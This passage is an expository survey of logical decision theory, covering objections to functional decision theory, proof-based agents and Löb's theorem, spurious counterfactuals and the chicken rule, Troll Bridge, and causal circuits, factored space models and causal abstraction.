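Schwarz wonders why the supposition has to be impossible. The agent could suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box, which is contingent. That would be enough for a predictor who studied her personally. It is less clear that it would work for a copy in another room. The copy's choice and the kind of agent she is both depend on the same algorithm, but the copy's choice doesn't depend on what kind of agent she is.

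Defenders replied in the comments, mainly about whether FDT agents do better. One argued that the cases in which they do worse are logically impossible if the predictor is perfect, and rarer than the other cases if she isn't. Schwarz answered that he had meant imperfect predictors. He agreed that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but he thinks a better test is how a theory does across many decision problems, however the agent came to face them. Another defender, quoted by a commenter, argued that someone who receives a blackmail letter can't assume that she is real, because she might be a hypothetical version of herself whose reaction the blackmailer is working out, and refusing to pay makes this likely. Schwarz replied that he was quite sure he was real and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical. Neither defender explained how to work out the consequences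 of a false supposition about F.

Schwarz describes a man deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. The man believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT, and he would rather exist miserably than not exist. If FDT recommends against having children, his father probably had none, so FDT tells him to have them. Schwarz considers this absurd, and can't see even a statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here than agents who follow causal decision theory. The advice depends on an arrow to the father's decision from F, the variable for the son's FDT output. Read literally, the FDT rule doesn't obviously provide that arrow. F stands for the function's output on the son's own probabilities and graph. The father had different beliefs, so his decision comes from the same function on a different input, and a different variable represents that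 output.

Schwarz's last worry about suppositions is whether we can suppose that FDT returns a different act for one problem while holding fixed the act it returns for another. If the other answers never change, the agent loses her connection to anyone whose inputs differ slightly from hers, including a predictor with a rough model of her. If they do change, she may choose an act here for its benefits in a different problem. Pearl's calculus gives a definite recommendation with or without an arrow between the variables for the two answers, but FDT has no rule for deciding whether to draw it.

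## Provable implication as the counterfactual

An agent that reasons by proof can do without a graph. It needs only its own source code and a program for its environment. It looks for proofs of sentences of the form "if my output is a, then the utility is u", and treats each one it finds as the answer to what would happen if it returned a. Vladimir Slepnev gave a precise model of such an agent in 2011, as Benson-Tilsen recounts in *UDT with known search order* (2014). The version that Soares and Fallenstein describe works like this, with PA for Peano arithmetic and U() for the program that returns the utility:

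```
def A():
    for u in outcomes, best first:
        for a in acts:
            if PA proves "A() = a → U() = u":
                return a
    return the first act
```

A search for a proof that doesn't exist might never end, so Soares and Fallenstein give the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a proof exists. They can assume such a device because they want to define a good choice, not build a machine that makes it.

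In Newcomb's problem, the agent starts with the largest sum on the list, $1,001,000. PA proves from the code that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000, so it could prove that an act yields $1,001,000 only if it also proved that the agent doesn't take that act. But the agent would take the act on finding the proof that it yields $1,001,000, and PA would have proved something false. Assuming that PA proves only truths, the agent finds no proof for $1,001,000 and moves on to $1,000,000, where it finds the proof for one-boxing and takes one box.

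The same argument works for any program the predictor might have written, provided PA can prove that the program agrees with A(). So nobody has to locate the agent's copies in the environment or draw arrows to them.

### Löb's theorem and the misleading proof

The trouble comes from what PA can prove about its own proofs. Logicians write □P for "PA proves P". The logic of this box is called provability logic, or GL after Gödel and Löb, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* dates its study as a modal logic to the early 1970s. The box obeys three rules:

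- If PA proves P, then PA proves □P.
- PA proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
- PA proves □P → □□P.

One might also expect PA to prove □P → P for every P, since this only means that PA's proof of P would be reliable. Löb's theorem, from 1953, rules this out. If PA proves □P → P, then PA already proves P. The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself, which PA proves equivalent to □L → P:

```
1. □L → □(□L → P)      from what L means
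2. □L → (□□L → □P)     second rule
3. □L → □□L            third rule
4. □L → □P             from 2 and 3
5. □L → P              from 4 and the assumption □P → P
6. L                   line 5 is what L means
7. □L                  first rule
8. P                   from 5 and 7
```

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where P is "0 = 1". There □P → P means that PA is consistent, so if PA proved its own consistency it would also prove 0 = 1.

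Demski and Garrabrant show what this does to a simple agent in the five-and-ten problem. The agent looks for a proof that taking the five yields x and taking the ten yields y, where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. Let P be the sentence "if A() = "five" then U() = 5, and if A() = "ten" then U() = 0". PA can reason as follows:

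```
1. Suppose □P.
2. The agent finds a proof with x > y, so A() = "five".
3. Then U() = 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. A() is not "ten", so the second half of P is vacuously true.
5. So P. This shows that □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
```

The agent then finds this proof and takes the five. Line 2 requires the search to run long enough to reach the proof, which an oracle guarantees. Demski and Garrabrant note that further thought wouldn't help the agent, because its conditional about the ten is true. That conditional is a spurious counterfactual, a provable implication that holds only because its antecedent is false.

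They also admit that they cheated slightly, since their agent takes the five if it finds a suitable proof and the ten only by default. Benson-Tilsen's agent treats the acts more equally. For each act, it goes down a list of possible utilities and records the first one that it can prove the act leads to. It then takes the act with the highest recorded utility. This agent can still wrongly take the five. Suppose both lists start with $0 and ties go to the five. If PA proves that the agent doesn't take the ten, then PA also proves that taking the ten yields $0, so the agent records $0 for the ten. Whatever it records for the five is at least as good, so it takes the five. This argument can be carried out in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that the agent doesn't take the ten. If ties go to the ten, the same argument with the acts swapped shows that the agent takes the ten.

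This derivation requires PA to prove which utility comes first on the agent's list. Benson-Tilsen concludes that such self-knowledge is dangerous, and proves that in simple environments the agent records either an act's true utility or the first one on its list. If PA proves that an act implies a wrong utility, it can also prove that the agent does not take the act. It can then prove that the act implies any utility on the list, so the agent records the first.

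An agent that looked for short proofs first would do well here, because it takes only a few lines to prove that the ten yields $10, but this depends on the environment. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, 2012) describes an agent that gets its proofs from a separate program. The agent checks each proof and takes an act if a valid proof shows that it is best. The program searches only for a proof that the $5 act is best, although the other act yields $10. If such a proof exists, the program finds it, the agent takes the $5 act, and the claim is then true. By Löb's theorem, the proof does exist, so the agent takes the worse act on the basis of a valid proof.

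The post then inserts a long calculation before the line that returns $10. This lengthens the natural proof that the other act is better, but the misleading proof stays about as short as before because it needs no step about the $10 line. If the long calculation ends in $0 instead, the agent might choose correctly, but for a spurious reason.

The same failure occurs without proofs. A logical inductor sets its probabilities like prices in a market where simple programs bet on mathematical sentences. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a trader that puts all its wealth into conditional bets that make one act look bad. The agent avoids that act, so the bets that depend on it are never settled. The trader loses nothing and can place the same bets again in the next round.

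### Taking the act that one has proved impossible

Vladimir Nesov's repair has the agent check, before the search, whether PA proves that it won't take some act. If so, the agent takes that act immediately. People call this playing chicken with the universe, or the chicken rule. If PA proves only truths, the rule never fires, because taking the act would make one of PA's theorems false. PA therefore never proves that the agent won't take an act, so no implication from an act to an outcome is provable vacuously.

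The rule blocks the five-and-ten derivation at line 2. Suppose again that PA proves P. PA also proves from the code of U() that taking the ten yields $10, whereas P implies that it yields $0, so PA proves that the agent doesn't take the ten. If the agent checks the ten first, the rule makes it take the ten, and P is false. PA can no longer derive P from □P, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

Benson-Tilsen has reservations about the repair. The agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether it would keep the rule if it could edit its own code. An agent that reasons with probabilities could take any act to which it assigns probability 0, but in one framework this may only raise the act's probability to an infinitesimal. Yet Benson-Tilsen also proves that, for agents of this kind, the only search order that guarantees the best available result starts every act's list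 with the best possible utility. This amounts to playing chicken, because if PA refuted an act, the agent would record the top utility for it and favor taking it.

Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm uses this order, going through the outcomes from best to worst. Its version in provability logic is called modal UDT. They argue that the algorithm is safe. If PA refutes some act, then PA also proves that the act leads to the best outcome, so the agent stops at the top of its list. It can't return the refuted act, because PA proves only truths. It must therefore return another act that provably leads to the best outcome, and since it takes that act, it gets that outcome.

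Some spurious proofs survive this repair. In Fallenstein's example with the two bills, if the agent considers the ten before the five, it first tries to prove that taking the ten yields $10, succeeds, and stops. PA can verify this short run, so it proves that the agent doesn't take the five, and therefore also that taking the five would yield $10. This is harmless, because the agent gets $10 anyway. If the agent considers the five first, it takes the ten only after failing to prove that taking the five yields $10. PA can't verify that failure without proving its own consistency, so it doesn't prove that the agent doesn't take the five, and the spurious proof doesn't exist. In general, the agent either gets the best outcome on its list or finds no spurious proofs.

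cousin_it (2017), in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, writes the whole agent as a formula. In the simplest case, A is the sentence "the agent acts", O is the sentence "it gets what it wants", and the agent acts if and only if it can prove that acting leads to O. In symbols, A ↔ □(A → O). This looks circular, but GL guarantees a solution whenever A occurs only inside boxes on the right-hand side, and any two solutions are provably equivalent. The post solves four cases:

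| What O is | What A is equivalent to | Does the agent get O? |
|---|---|---|
| True regardless | True | Yes |
| False regardless | "PA is inconsistent" | No |
| A | True | Yes |
| Not A | "PA is inconsistent" | Yes |

In the last row the agent gets O by not acting. It would act only if PA proved that it doesn't act, which could happen only if PA were inconsistent. The third row covers both standard problems. A can stand for taking the ten and O for getting $10, or A for one-boxing and O for getting the million. The general version collects every provable implication from an act to an outcome and picks the act with the best outcome. It has no separate chicken rule, but Demski points out in a comment that it contains one implicitly, since an agent that proved it wouldn't take an act could also prove that the act would lead to a wonderful outcome, and so would want to take it.

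These guarantees apply only when the agent reasons about itself. Soares and Fallenstein use the same procedure to advise a program that always returns "Low", when "High" yields 3, "Med" yields 2 and "Low" yields 1. PA proves that the program returns neither "High" nor "Med", so it also proves that returning either one implies a payoff of 3. If the procedure considers "Med" first, it recommends "Med". In a sense, the repair doesn't provide a counterfactual for an act that the agent provably won't take. It only ensures that the agent rarely needs one, and that when PA does refute an act, the mistake doesn't lower the agent's payoff.

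The procedure also needs PA to prove that some act leads to a good outcome. PA may be too weak if other agents are searching for proofs about what this agent will do. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* addresses this for problems where the outcome provably depends only on the act, not on the code behind it. It reports that modal UDT does at least as well on such a problem as any rival definable in provability logic, if modal UDT's proof system can prove what the rival does and gets. So someone has to supply a strong enough theory, much as someone had to supply FDT's graph. No single theory is enough for every such problem, because a problem can be designed to compute what modal UDT would do with that theory and give the top prize only for a different act.

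### Pearl's rules in terms of provability

Composition and the other two axioms provide a further test, since a good counterfactual might be expected to obey them. A 2015 blog post translates Pearl's "Y would be y if one set X to x" as □(x → y), where x and y can be any sentences of arithmetic. The table gives the post's translations of the three axioms. It also includes an assumption the post doesn't test, that a variable has exactly one value after an intervention.

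| Rule | Translation | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | □(x → x) | Always |
| Composition | If □(x → w), then □(x and w → y) exactly when □(x → y) | Always |
| Reversibility | If □(x and w → y) and □(x and y → w), then □(x → y) | Not always |
| Exactly one value | □(x → Y = y) for exactly one y | Not always |

Effectiveness is trivial. Composition holds because if PA proves x → w, it proves the same consequences from x as from x and w together.

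For reversibility, the post removes the boxes and writes out the truth table. The formula without boxes is false only when x is true and both y and w are false. The post concludes from this that reversibility holds if and only if PA proves that x implies y or x implies w. Only the "if" direction is right. If PA proves the condition, it also proves the formula without boxes, and the second rule for □ then gives reversibility.

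The other half is a mistake, because the derivation treats □(P → Q) as equivalent to □P → □Q. The second can hold merely because PA doesn't prove P. For example, let x be a tautology, y "PA is consistent" and w "0 = 1". PA doesn't prove that y or w is true, so the condition fails. But PA doesn't prove y → w either, so one of reversibility's premises fails and the rule holds vacuously. When both premises do hold, PA proves that y and w are equivalent given x, so "x implies y or x implies w" amounts to "x implies y", which is the rule's conclusion. The condition therefore gives no independent way to tell when reversibility holds.

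The rule can fail, as another example that isn't in the post shows. Let x again be a tautology, y "PA is consistent" and w "PA doesn't prove that PA is consistent". PA proves that y and w are equivalent, by Gödel's second theorem, so both premises hold. But PA doesn't prove y, so the conclusion fails. This can't happen in a causal graph without loops, because influence runs one way. Provable implication can run both ways, so PA can prove that two sentences imply each other without proving either.

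A failure of reversibility may not matter much. Lewis's counterfactuals don't obey it in general either, and the post treats it as less essential than the other two axioms. It matters more to an agent that x imply exactly one value of Y, and this requirement fails in two ways. If PA refutes x, then □(x → Y = y) holds for every y. If PA can't decide the value of Y given x, it may hold for none. For example, let Y be 1 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise. If x is a tautology, PA proves neither x → Y = 1 nor x → Y = 0.

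All three of Pearl's axioms hold when PA refutes x, because every implication from x is then provable. An agent could check them all in the five-and-ten problem and find nothing wrong. The chicken rule removes the first kind of failure by ensuring that PA refutes none of the agent's acts, so PA proves at most one utility for each. In a simple environment PA also proves at least one, so the agent gets a definite utility for each act, as it would from Pearl's models. Any utility that PA proves for the act the agent takes is correct, since PA proves only truths.

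### When the shorter proof is the wrong one

Even when both kinds of proof exist, one might hope to tell them apart by length. Scott Garrabrant conjectured informally that if PA has a short proof of φ → ψ, and only a much longer proof of φ → not-ψ or none at all, then ψ is what would happen if φ were true. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* refutes this with two short programs:

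```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        return 10 if PA is consistent else 0
    return 5

def A():
    return 1 if PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10" else 2
```

PA can reason about them as follows:

```
1. Suppose A() = 1.
2. The agent's search succeeded, so □(A() = 1 → U() = 10).
3. PA can verify that the search succeeded, so □(A() = 1).
4. From 2 and 3, □(U() = 10).
5. After A() = 1, U() is 10 only if PA is consistent,
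   so PA proves that PA is consistent.
6. By Gödel's second theorem, PA is inconsistent.
7. So U() = 0.
```

PA therefore proves that if the agent returns 1, it gets 0. PA doesn't prove that if the agent returns 1, it doesn't get 0, because PA can't rule out its own inconsistency. If PA were inconsistent, the search would succeed trivially, and the agent would return 1 and get 0. Garrabrant's conjecture therefore implies that the agent would get 0 if it returned 1. The agent actually returns 2 and gets 5.

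The intuitive answer is that returning 1 would have yielded 10, because PA is consistent and an agent's choice doesn't change that. The post defends this answer by pointing out that the step in line 2 goes from the act back to the proof search that caused it, though intuition may be unreliable in such a strange case. An intervention on a causal graph cuts this link. Setting a node for A() to 1 would leave the consistency of PA unchanged and yield 10.

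The counterexample also works when both implications are provable. Suppose the agent searches only for proofs up to some length n. The misleading proof is still short, since its length grows only with the logarithm of n. PA can also prove that returning 1 yields 10, by running the whole search and showing that the agent returns 2. But that proof must be longer than n. If it weren't, the agent would find it and return 1, and PA could verify this and so prove its own consistency.

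None of the failures of Pearl's rules explains the original example. PA doesn't refute the antecedent A() = 1, and it proves exactly one utility for it. The agent has an implicit chicken rule, because if PA refuted A() = 1, it would also prove that A() = 1 yields 10, and the agent would return 1. The chicken rule ensures that PA proves at most one utility for each act, but that utility can still be wrong.

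### Troll Bridge

*Troll Bridge* presents much the same example as a story, and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll lives under the bridge and blows it up if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. In the first version, crossing yields +10 if PA is consistent and −10 if it isn't, while wading through the stream yields 0. An agent that acts on the best outcome it can prove never crosses, for the reasons just given.

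The post objects to this agent's certainty that the bridge would explode, which seems crazy because it treats crossing as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent. It doesn't object to the agent's choice, since the bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, and the agent can't prove that it is. The post compares this to the smoking lesion problem, with inconsistency in place of the lesion. On this view, an agent that uses provable implication is a kind of evidential decision theorist, because it treats an act as information to add to what it knows.

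The post's second version shows that even an agent with probabilities doesn't weigh the small chance of inconsistency against the gain from crossing. The agent gives probability 0 to anything that its logic refutes. It also plays chicken, which means that it crosses if it gives crossing probability 0, and doesn't cross if it gives not crossing probability 0. Otherwise it takes the act with the higher expected utility, and doesn't cross if the two are equal. The troll now blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because it gave crossing probability 0. Let P be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the utility is −10".

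```
1. Suppose □P.
2. Suppose the agent crosses.
3. Its beliefs respect proofs, so it expects −10 from crossing
   and 0 from staying. It can't be crossing for the utility.
4. So it crosses because it gives crossing probability 0.
5. The troll blows up the bridge, and the utility is −10.
6. So P. This shows that □P → P.
7. By Löb's theorem, the agent's logic proves P.
```

The agent therefore expects −10 from crossing and does not cross. It would refuse to cross for a gain of 10 however small the loss from the explosion, even 0.000001, because it is certain that the explosion would happen if it crossed. If the agent crosses when its options tie, the troll can also punish crossing after a tie, and the same proof works.

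Random exploration doesn't solve the problem, because the troll can count it as another dumb reason for crossing. Dropping the assumption that the agent sees every logical consequence at once doesn't solve it either. According to the post, an agent that uses a logical inductor might cross for a long time, getting +10 each time, until it finds the proof and refuses to cross from then on.

An agent that learns only from rewards could also fail, since the troll might punish its experiments. But it would cross if it started out confident that crossing was good, whereas the agents in the proof refuse to cross regardless of their initial beliefs.

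A commenter finds the agent's reasoning in Troll Bridge sane when put another way. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so that its own logic is consistent. But then its logic is inconsistent and the bridge blows up, so it had better not cross. The reply compares this to a chess player considering an odd-looking move, who has to work out its consequences without first assuming that only a lunatic would make it. Otherwise the player's reasoning may be circular, with the move avoided because it looks insane and looking insane only because it is avoided. The commenter asks for an example of an agent that makes this mistake in chess. The reply concedes that such cases are rare and treats Troll Bridge as a test of theories of counterfactuals rather than a likely danger.

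Troll Bridge is an awkward test for the repairs described above because every version of the problem relies on some form of the chicken rule. An agent that respects logic can't cross the bridge if it uses the rule, but dropping the rule brings back spurious proofs in ordinary cases like the five-and-ten problem, which the post describes as much more common.

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski proposes separating what the agent would infer if it learned that it crosses from what it expects to happen if it crosses. Provable implication treats these as the same, but the agent needn't calculate the second from the first. A looser connection between the agent's beliefs and its proofs might also block the argument, but Demski doesn't want to rely on the agent being careless about logic, because improving its reasoning would then make its decisions worse.

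Eisenstat originally suggested treating these counterfactual expectations much as probability theory treats beliefs, with a few rules of coherence but no prescribed correct opinion about everything. One of these is the consistency rule, which requires the counterfactual for the action the agent takes to match what really happens. An agent could then prove that crossing leads to −10, still expect +10 from crossing, and cross. This blocks line 3 of the proof, where proving that crossing is bad was enough to rule out crossing for the utility.

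Demski thinks this is too permissive. It allows an agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and he argues that if an agent's counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones, one can offer it a set of bets on which it is sure to lose money. He therefore wants the two kinds of expectation to agree in reality but allows them to differ inside a supposition.

He illustrates this with an agent whose conditional and counterfactual expectations are both +10 for crossing and 0 for staying. Suppose, as in line 1, that the agent has proved that crossing leads to −10. Its conditional expectation for crossing falls, but its counterfactual expectation can stay at +10. Under this supposition, the agent therefore crosses because it expects more utility, the troll leaves the bridge alone, and the agent gets +10. The step from □P to P fails, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply. The agent never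 finds the proof, so the two expectations never differ.

A troll could punish agents whose two expectations differ inside the supposition. Demski replies that this troll would punish everyone who doesn't reason like an evidential decision theorist, and evidential decision theorists don't cross anyway. No agent could then cross safely, so refusing to cross would no longer be a mistake.

In the illustration, the two expectations agree only because Demski chose them that way. He would like rules that make them converge as an agent learns, at least when it gets good feedback, without forcing them to be equal at every moment, but he hadn't constructed such rules when he wrote the post. The approach also gives up some of the appeal of proof search, because the agent would have to learn its counterfactuals or start with them instead of getting them from PA.

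## Circuits and the question of what computes the agent's function

A provable implication can lead from an act back to the search that produced it, and the agent in Troll Bridge goes wrong by reasoning in that direction. Signals in a circuit travel only one way. A Boolean circuit is a set of gates joined by wires that carry 0 or 1. Each gate computes its output from its incoming wires by a fixed rule such as AND or NOT, and no chain of wires leads from a gate back to itself. Intervening on a wire means disconnecting it from the gate that drives it and setting it to a constant, while the other gates keep their rules.

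This is Pearl's do() with gates in place of equations. In *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator*, Makhija (2026) proves that deleting the arrows into a variable and replacing its rule with a constant, two common descriptions of an intervention, agree about what depends on what. Makhija draws an arrow from W to V whenever changing W alone can change what V's rule returns, so replacing V's rule with a constant removes exactly the arrows into V. The two descriptions can differ if a graph is drawn by hand, because it may contain arrows that no rule uses. The arrows also don't show which constant the variable was set to.

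An arrow from one variable to another doesn't guarantee that intervening on the first changes the second. In one of Makhija's examples, B copies A, and Y is 1 if A and B differ and 0 otherwise. Y's rule uses A, so there is an arrow from A to Y, but setting A to 0 or 1 leaves Y at 0 because B changes too. If A is the output of the agent's algorithm and B is a perfect prediction of it, Y represents whether the predictor was wrong, which the agent can't change by choosing differently.

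The five-and-ten problem is as easy here as on the FDT graph. If the agent's circuit always outputs 1, for "ten", we can cut its output wire and feed 0, for "five", into the far end, which yields $5. This doesn't contradict the theorem that the circuit outputs 1, because that theorem is about the uncut circuit.

In Newcomb's problem, suppose a single wire leaves the agent's circuit and forks, with one branch going to the box and the other to the act. A logical decision theorist cuts the wire before the fork, while a causal decision theorist cuts only the branch to the act. If the predictor has built her own copy of the agent's circuit, each circuit has a separate output wire, and whoever applies logical decision theory has to know to cut both.

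### One table, two circuits

Here are two circuits with input x and output z:

```
circuit 1:   y := x    z := x
circuit 2:   y := x    z := y
```

In both, z equals x, so they have the same input-output table. They even agree on the wire in between. But suppose x is 1 and somebody sets y to 0:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either circuit, left alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit 1 with y set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
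| Circuit 2 with y set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A function's input-output behaviour therefore doesn't determine what would have happened if a step in its computation had come out differently. That can depend on which circuit computes the function.

Let x be the output of the agent's algorithm, y the physical act and z the contents of the opaque box, where 1 means "one-boxing" for x and y and "full" for z. Circuit 1 is Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. In circuit 2, somebody watches the act and then decides whether to fill the box. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes in circuit 1 and one box in circuit 2, although in both circuits the box is full exactly when the agent takes one box. An FDT agent sets x, so she takes one box in both circuits and doesn't need to know which one she is in.

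The difference between such circuits is physical and testable. A 1,000-ohm resistor with one volt across it carries one milliamp, whether the power supply fixes the voltage or the current. Replacing it with a 2,000-ohm resistor halves the current if the supply fixes the voltage, and doubles the voltage if the supply fixes the current. Measuring only the original resistor would not distinguish the two supplies.

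FDT is not defined in terms of wires. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which also presents the theory, explains subjunctive dependence in terms of multiple implementations of the same mathematical function. This works if the agent intervenes only on the function's output, since every implementation shares it. The agent still has to know how the output connects to everything else, which the function's table doesn't specify.

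### Surgery on diagrams and repeating circuits

*Causal Inference by String Diagram Surgery* (Jacobs, Kissinger and Zanasi, 2018) describes the cutting of wires algebraically. A string diagram consists of boxes with input and output wires, and the boxes can be joined end to end or placed side by side. Special pieces copy a wire, discard it, or start a new one with a uniformly random value. A separate interpretation assigns each box a table of conditional probabilities, and joining boxes end to end corresponds to multiplying their tables as matrices.

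An intervention on X changes the diagram before anyone interprets it. It removes the box that produces X, discards that box's inputs and gives X a new random value. It can therefore distinguish diagrams with the same overall probabilities, such as those for circuits 1 and 2. In Jacobs and colleagues' example, 30% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers get cancer. A scientist draws a wire from smoking to cancer, and a tobacco company adds a hidden common cause with wires to both. Both diagrams can fit the data. After an intervention on smoking, the gap between 30% and 10% remains in the scientist's diagram but could disappear in the company's.

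The random value makes the cut resemble a clinical trial that randomly assigns people to smoke or not. To find the effect of a particular value, one looks at the cases in which it came up. This avoids 0/0 for an agent who is certain that her algorithm F returns "one", because F still returns "two" half the time in the cut diagram. With the 99% predictor, the box is full in 1% of those cases.

But random values cause trouble when an algorithm occurs twice, a case that Jacobs and colleagues' diagrams for probability models don't include. Their cut is a functor, meaning it respects the way diagrams are joined, so it replaces the box for X wherever it occurs. If the agent's box occurs once in the agent and once in the predictor, the cut replaces each with its own random value. The act and the prediction are then independent, and the agent would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. A logical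 decision theorist therefore has to use the same constant in both places, or draw a single box and copy its output.

Finding the places is easier if one draws the whole computation as a circuit. This is possible even for a program that calls itself, such as the usual one for the Fibonacci numbers:

```
def fib(n):
    if n < 2:
        return n
    return fib(n - 1) + fib(n - 2)
```

Each call to fib becomes a copy of the same subcircuit, which contains further copies. The full circuit is infinite, but it has a finite description because it repeats. It still returns an answer for any whole number n, since the output of a copy that receives 0 or 1 doesn't depend on the copies inside it.

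One can now ask what fib(4) would be if fib(2) were 10, without contradicting arithmetic. Normally fib(2) is 1 and fib(4) is 3. But fib(2) occurs twice in the circuit for fib(4), once directly and once inside fib(3). Changing either copy alone makes fib(4) equal 12, and changing both makes it 21. A program that stores and reuses each result computes fib(2) only once, so its answer is always 21. In code, the corresponding choice is whether to edit one call or the shared definition.

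A computer could find every exact copy of a subcircuit by comparing parts of the diagram, but it would miss a predictor who wrote the agent's algorithm differently.

### Independence among deterministic variables

Some proposals for finding FDT's graph check it against independences, which can be read off the graph using d-separation, the path-blocking test from the do-calculus. Inferring a graph from data normally also requires assuming that the graph shows every independence. This assumption, called faithfulness, fails when gates are deterministic.

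*Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a list of numbers X, their mean Y, and a noisy copy Z of the mean. If we know the mean, we learn nothing more about Z from the list. If we know the list, we already know the mean, so we learn nothing more about it from Z. The natural graph is X → Y → Z, but d-separation never separates two variables joined by an arrow, so this graph doesn't show the second independence. No other graph can represent both independences correctly, because any graph that separates Z from X given Y, and Z from Y given X, also separates Z from both of them when nothing is given, even though Z depends on the mean.

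The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem with the 99% predictor, where the act is an exact copy of F and the prediction is a noisy copy. Once we know either F or the act, learning the other gives no more information about the prediction. So we can't determine from these independences whether the predictor responds to the algorithm's output or to the act. An FDT agent takes one box on both graphs, but a causal decision theorist's choice depends on which graph is correct.

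Garrabrant and colleagues replace the graph with a set of independent factors, similar to separate coin flips. Every variable, including the output of any gate, is a function of these factors. A variable's history is the smallest set of factors that determines it. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories don't overlap, and one variable comes before another if its history is part of the other's.

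Suppose the factors are two coins, and D records whether they differ. If both coins are fair, the first coin is statistically independent of D, but their histories overlap because D depends on both coins. The independence is an accident of the exact probabilities, and a slight bias in the second coin would destroy it. (The paper biases the first coin instead, which isn't enough, since a fair second coin keeps D independent of the first.)

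Learning something can enlarge a history. If we learn that the coins match, the first coin's history grows to include both coins, because neither can now vary without the other. The definition allows for this by requiring that every remaining possibility for the factors inside a history be compatible with every remaining possibility for the factors outside it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that two variables are structurally independent given a third exactly when they are statistically independent given it under every probability distribution that keeps the factors independent. The definition also handles the list and its mean. Given the list, the mean can't vary, so its history is empty and doesn't overlap with Z's.

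They also show how to turn any ordinary causal graph into such a model, with a separate factor for each variable under each combination of its parents' values. In the Newcomb graph, the prediction gets one factor for what the predictor expects if F returns "one" and another for what she expects if F returns "two".

This gives an agent a better test of independence but doesn't identify what to intervene on. F and the act have the same history, so neither comes strictly before the other. If F's output is fixed in the model, that output has an empty history, which makes it structurally independent of everything, even a perfect copy. An agent that already knows what it will do therefore needs a model in which its output can still take more than one value. The definitions also cover only independence and order, so they don't specify what happens to other variables when someone sets one.

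### When two devices compute the same function

All of this assumes that we can tell which physical devices run the agent's algorithm. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that there is no fact of the matter. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the first doesn't. For 2 + 2, the ordinary calculator shows 4 and the foreign one shows −4. If the minus sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator computes the sum and then negates it, so the two run different algorithms. If a minus sign abroad marks a positive number, they run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill concludes that whether a predictor runs the agent's algorithm depends on how we interpret the predictor's symbols, so FDT recommends taking one box on one interpretation and two on another.

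The calculator example doesn't seem to establish quite that much. On either reading, the displays depend on the same sum. If the sum were 5, one would show 5 and the other −5. An agent who cares about dependence, and not only about identical algorithms, can take one box whether or not the predictor's notation is reversed. MacAskill expects this reply and thinks dependence between different algorithms is just as indeterminate.

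His broader worry is that physical processes can be mapped onto too many algorithms. Most accounts say that a process runs an algorithm if its states map onto the algorithm's states, so with enough freedom in choosing the map, a great many processes run a great many algorithms. If some part of the US economy happened to match the agent's algorithm, supposing that the algorithm had a different output would mean supposing that the economy was different too. In the comments on MacAskill's post, Demski agrees that a successful account shouldn't allow this. But he thinks he needs facts about which computations a physical system runs anyway, for instance to say which systems are conscious.

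Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, provide a stricter criterion, though not for this purpose. They ask when a coarse causal model faithfully summarises a detailed one. A function assigns a coarse state to every detailed state. Intervening in the detailed model and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention first and carrying it out in the coarse model.

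They illustrate this with 99 voters in three groups of 33, where the members of each group respond alike to two campaign advertisements. The coarse model keeps only each group's total and the winner. Running an advertisement means the same thing in both models, but forcing the third voter to vote yes has no clear meaning in the coarse one.

In an earlier definition, Rubenstein and colleagues let the modeller choose separately how to translate states and how to translate interventions. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) describes a coarse model that satisfies this definition even though it has lost a causal link, because rearranging values with equal probabilities doesn't affect whether the definition is met. Beckers and Halpern consider the definition too permissive, so they derive the translation of interventions from the translation of states. Their definition of strong abstraction also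 requires every intervention in the coarse model to correspond to one in the detailed model. In the version they expect to be most useful, constructive abstraction, the modeller sorts the detailed variables into groups and computes each coarse variable from one group. They conjectured that under a few technical conditions every strong abstraction has this form, but *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) reports counterexamples.

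The criterion helps with MacAskill's economy case. To meet it, a set of prices would have to keep matching the steps of the agent's algorithm when somebody intervened on the prices that stand for any one step, and an accidental match would probably fail. The criterion doesn't choose between readings of the foreign calculator, since both translations meet it. It also lets devices with different internal structures compute the same function. For example, a coarse model that contains only x and z faithfully summarizes both circuit 1 and circuit 2.

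It is less helpful with copies. Suppose we combine the outputs of the agent and of the predictor's separate copy into one variable F. The translation has to cover every detailed state, including those in which someone has forced the copies to disagree. The payoff is $1,001,000 if only the agent's copy returns "two" and nothing if only the predictor's does. An F with two values gets at least one of these payoffs wrong. An F with four values gets them all right, but then the agent can suppose that it two-boxes and the box is full.

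The modeller can avoid this by allowing only interventions that set both copies alike. Beckers and Halpern's plain definition of abstraction permits this restriction, but strong abstraction doesn't. So an FDT agent can legitimately summarize the physical facts with a single variable for all its copies, but only if the modeller has ruled out the intervention that a causal decision theorist would use.

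### Steps in a computation and logical facts

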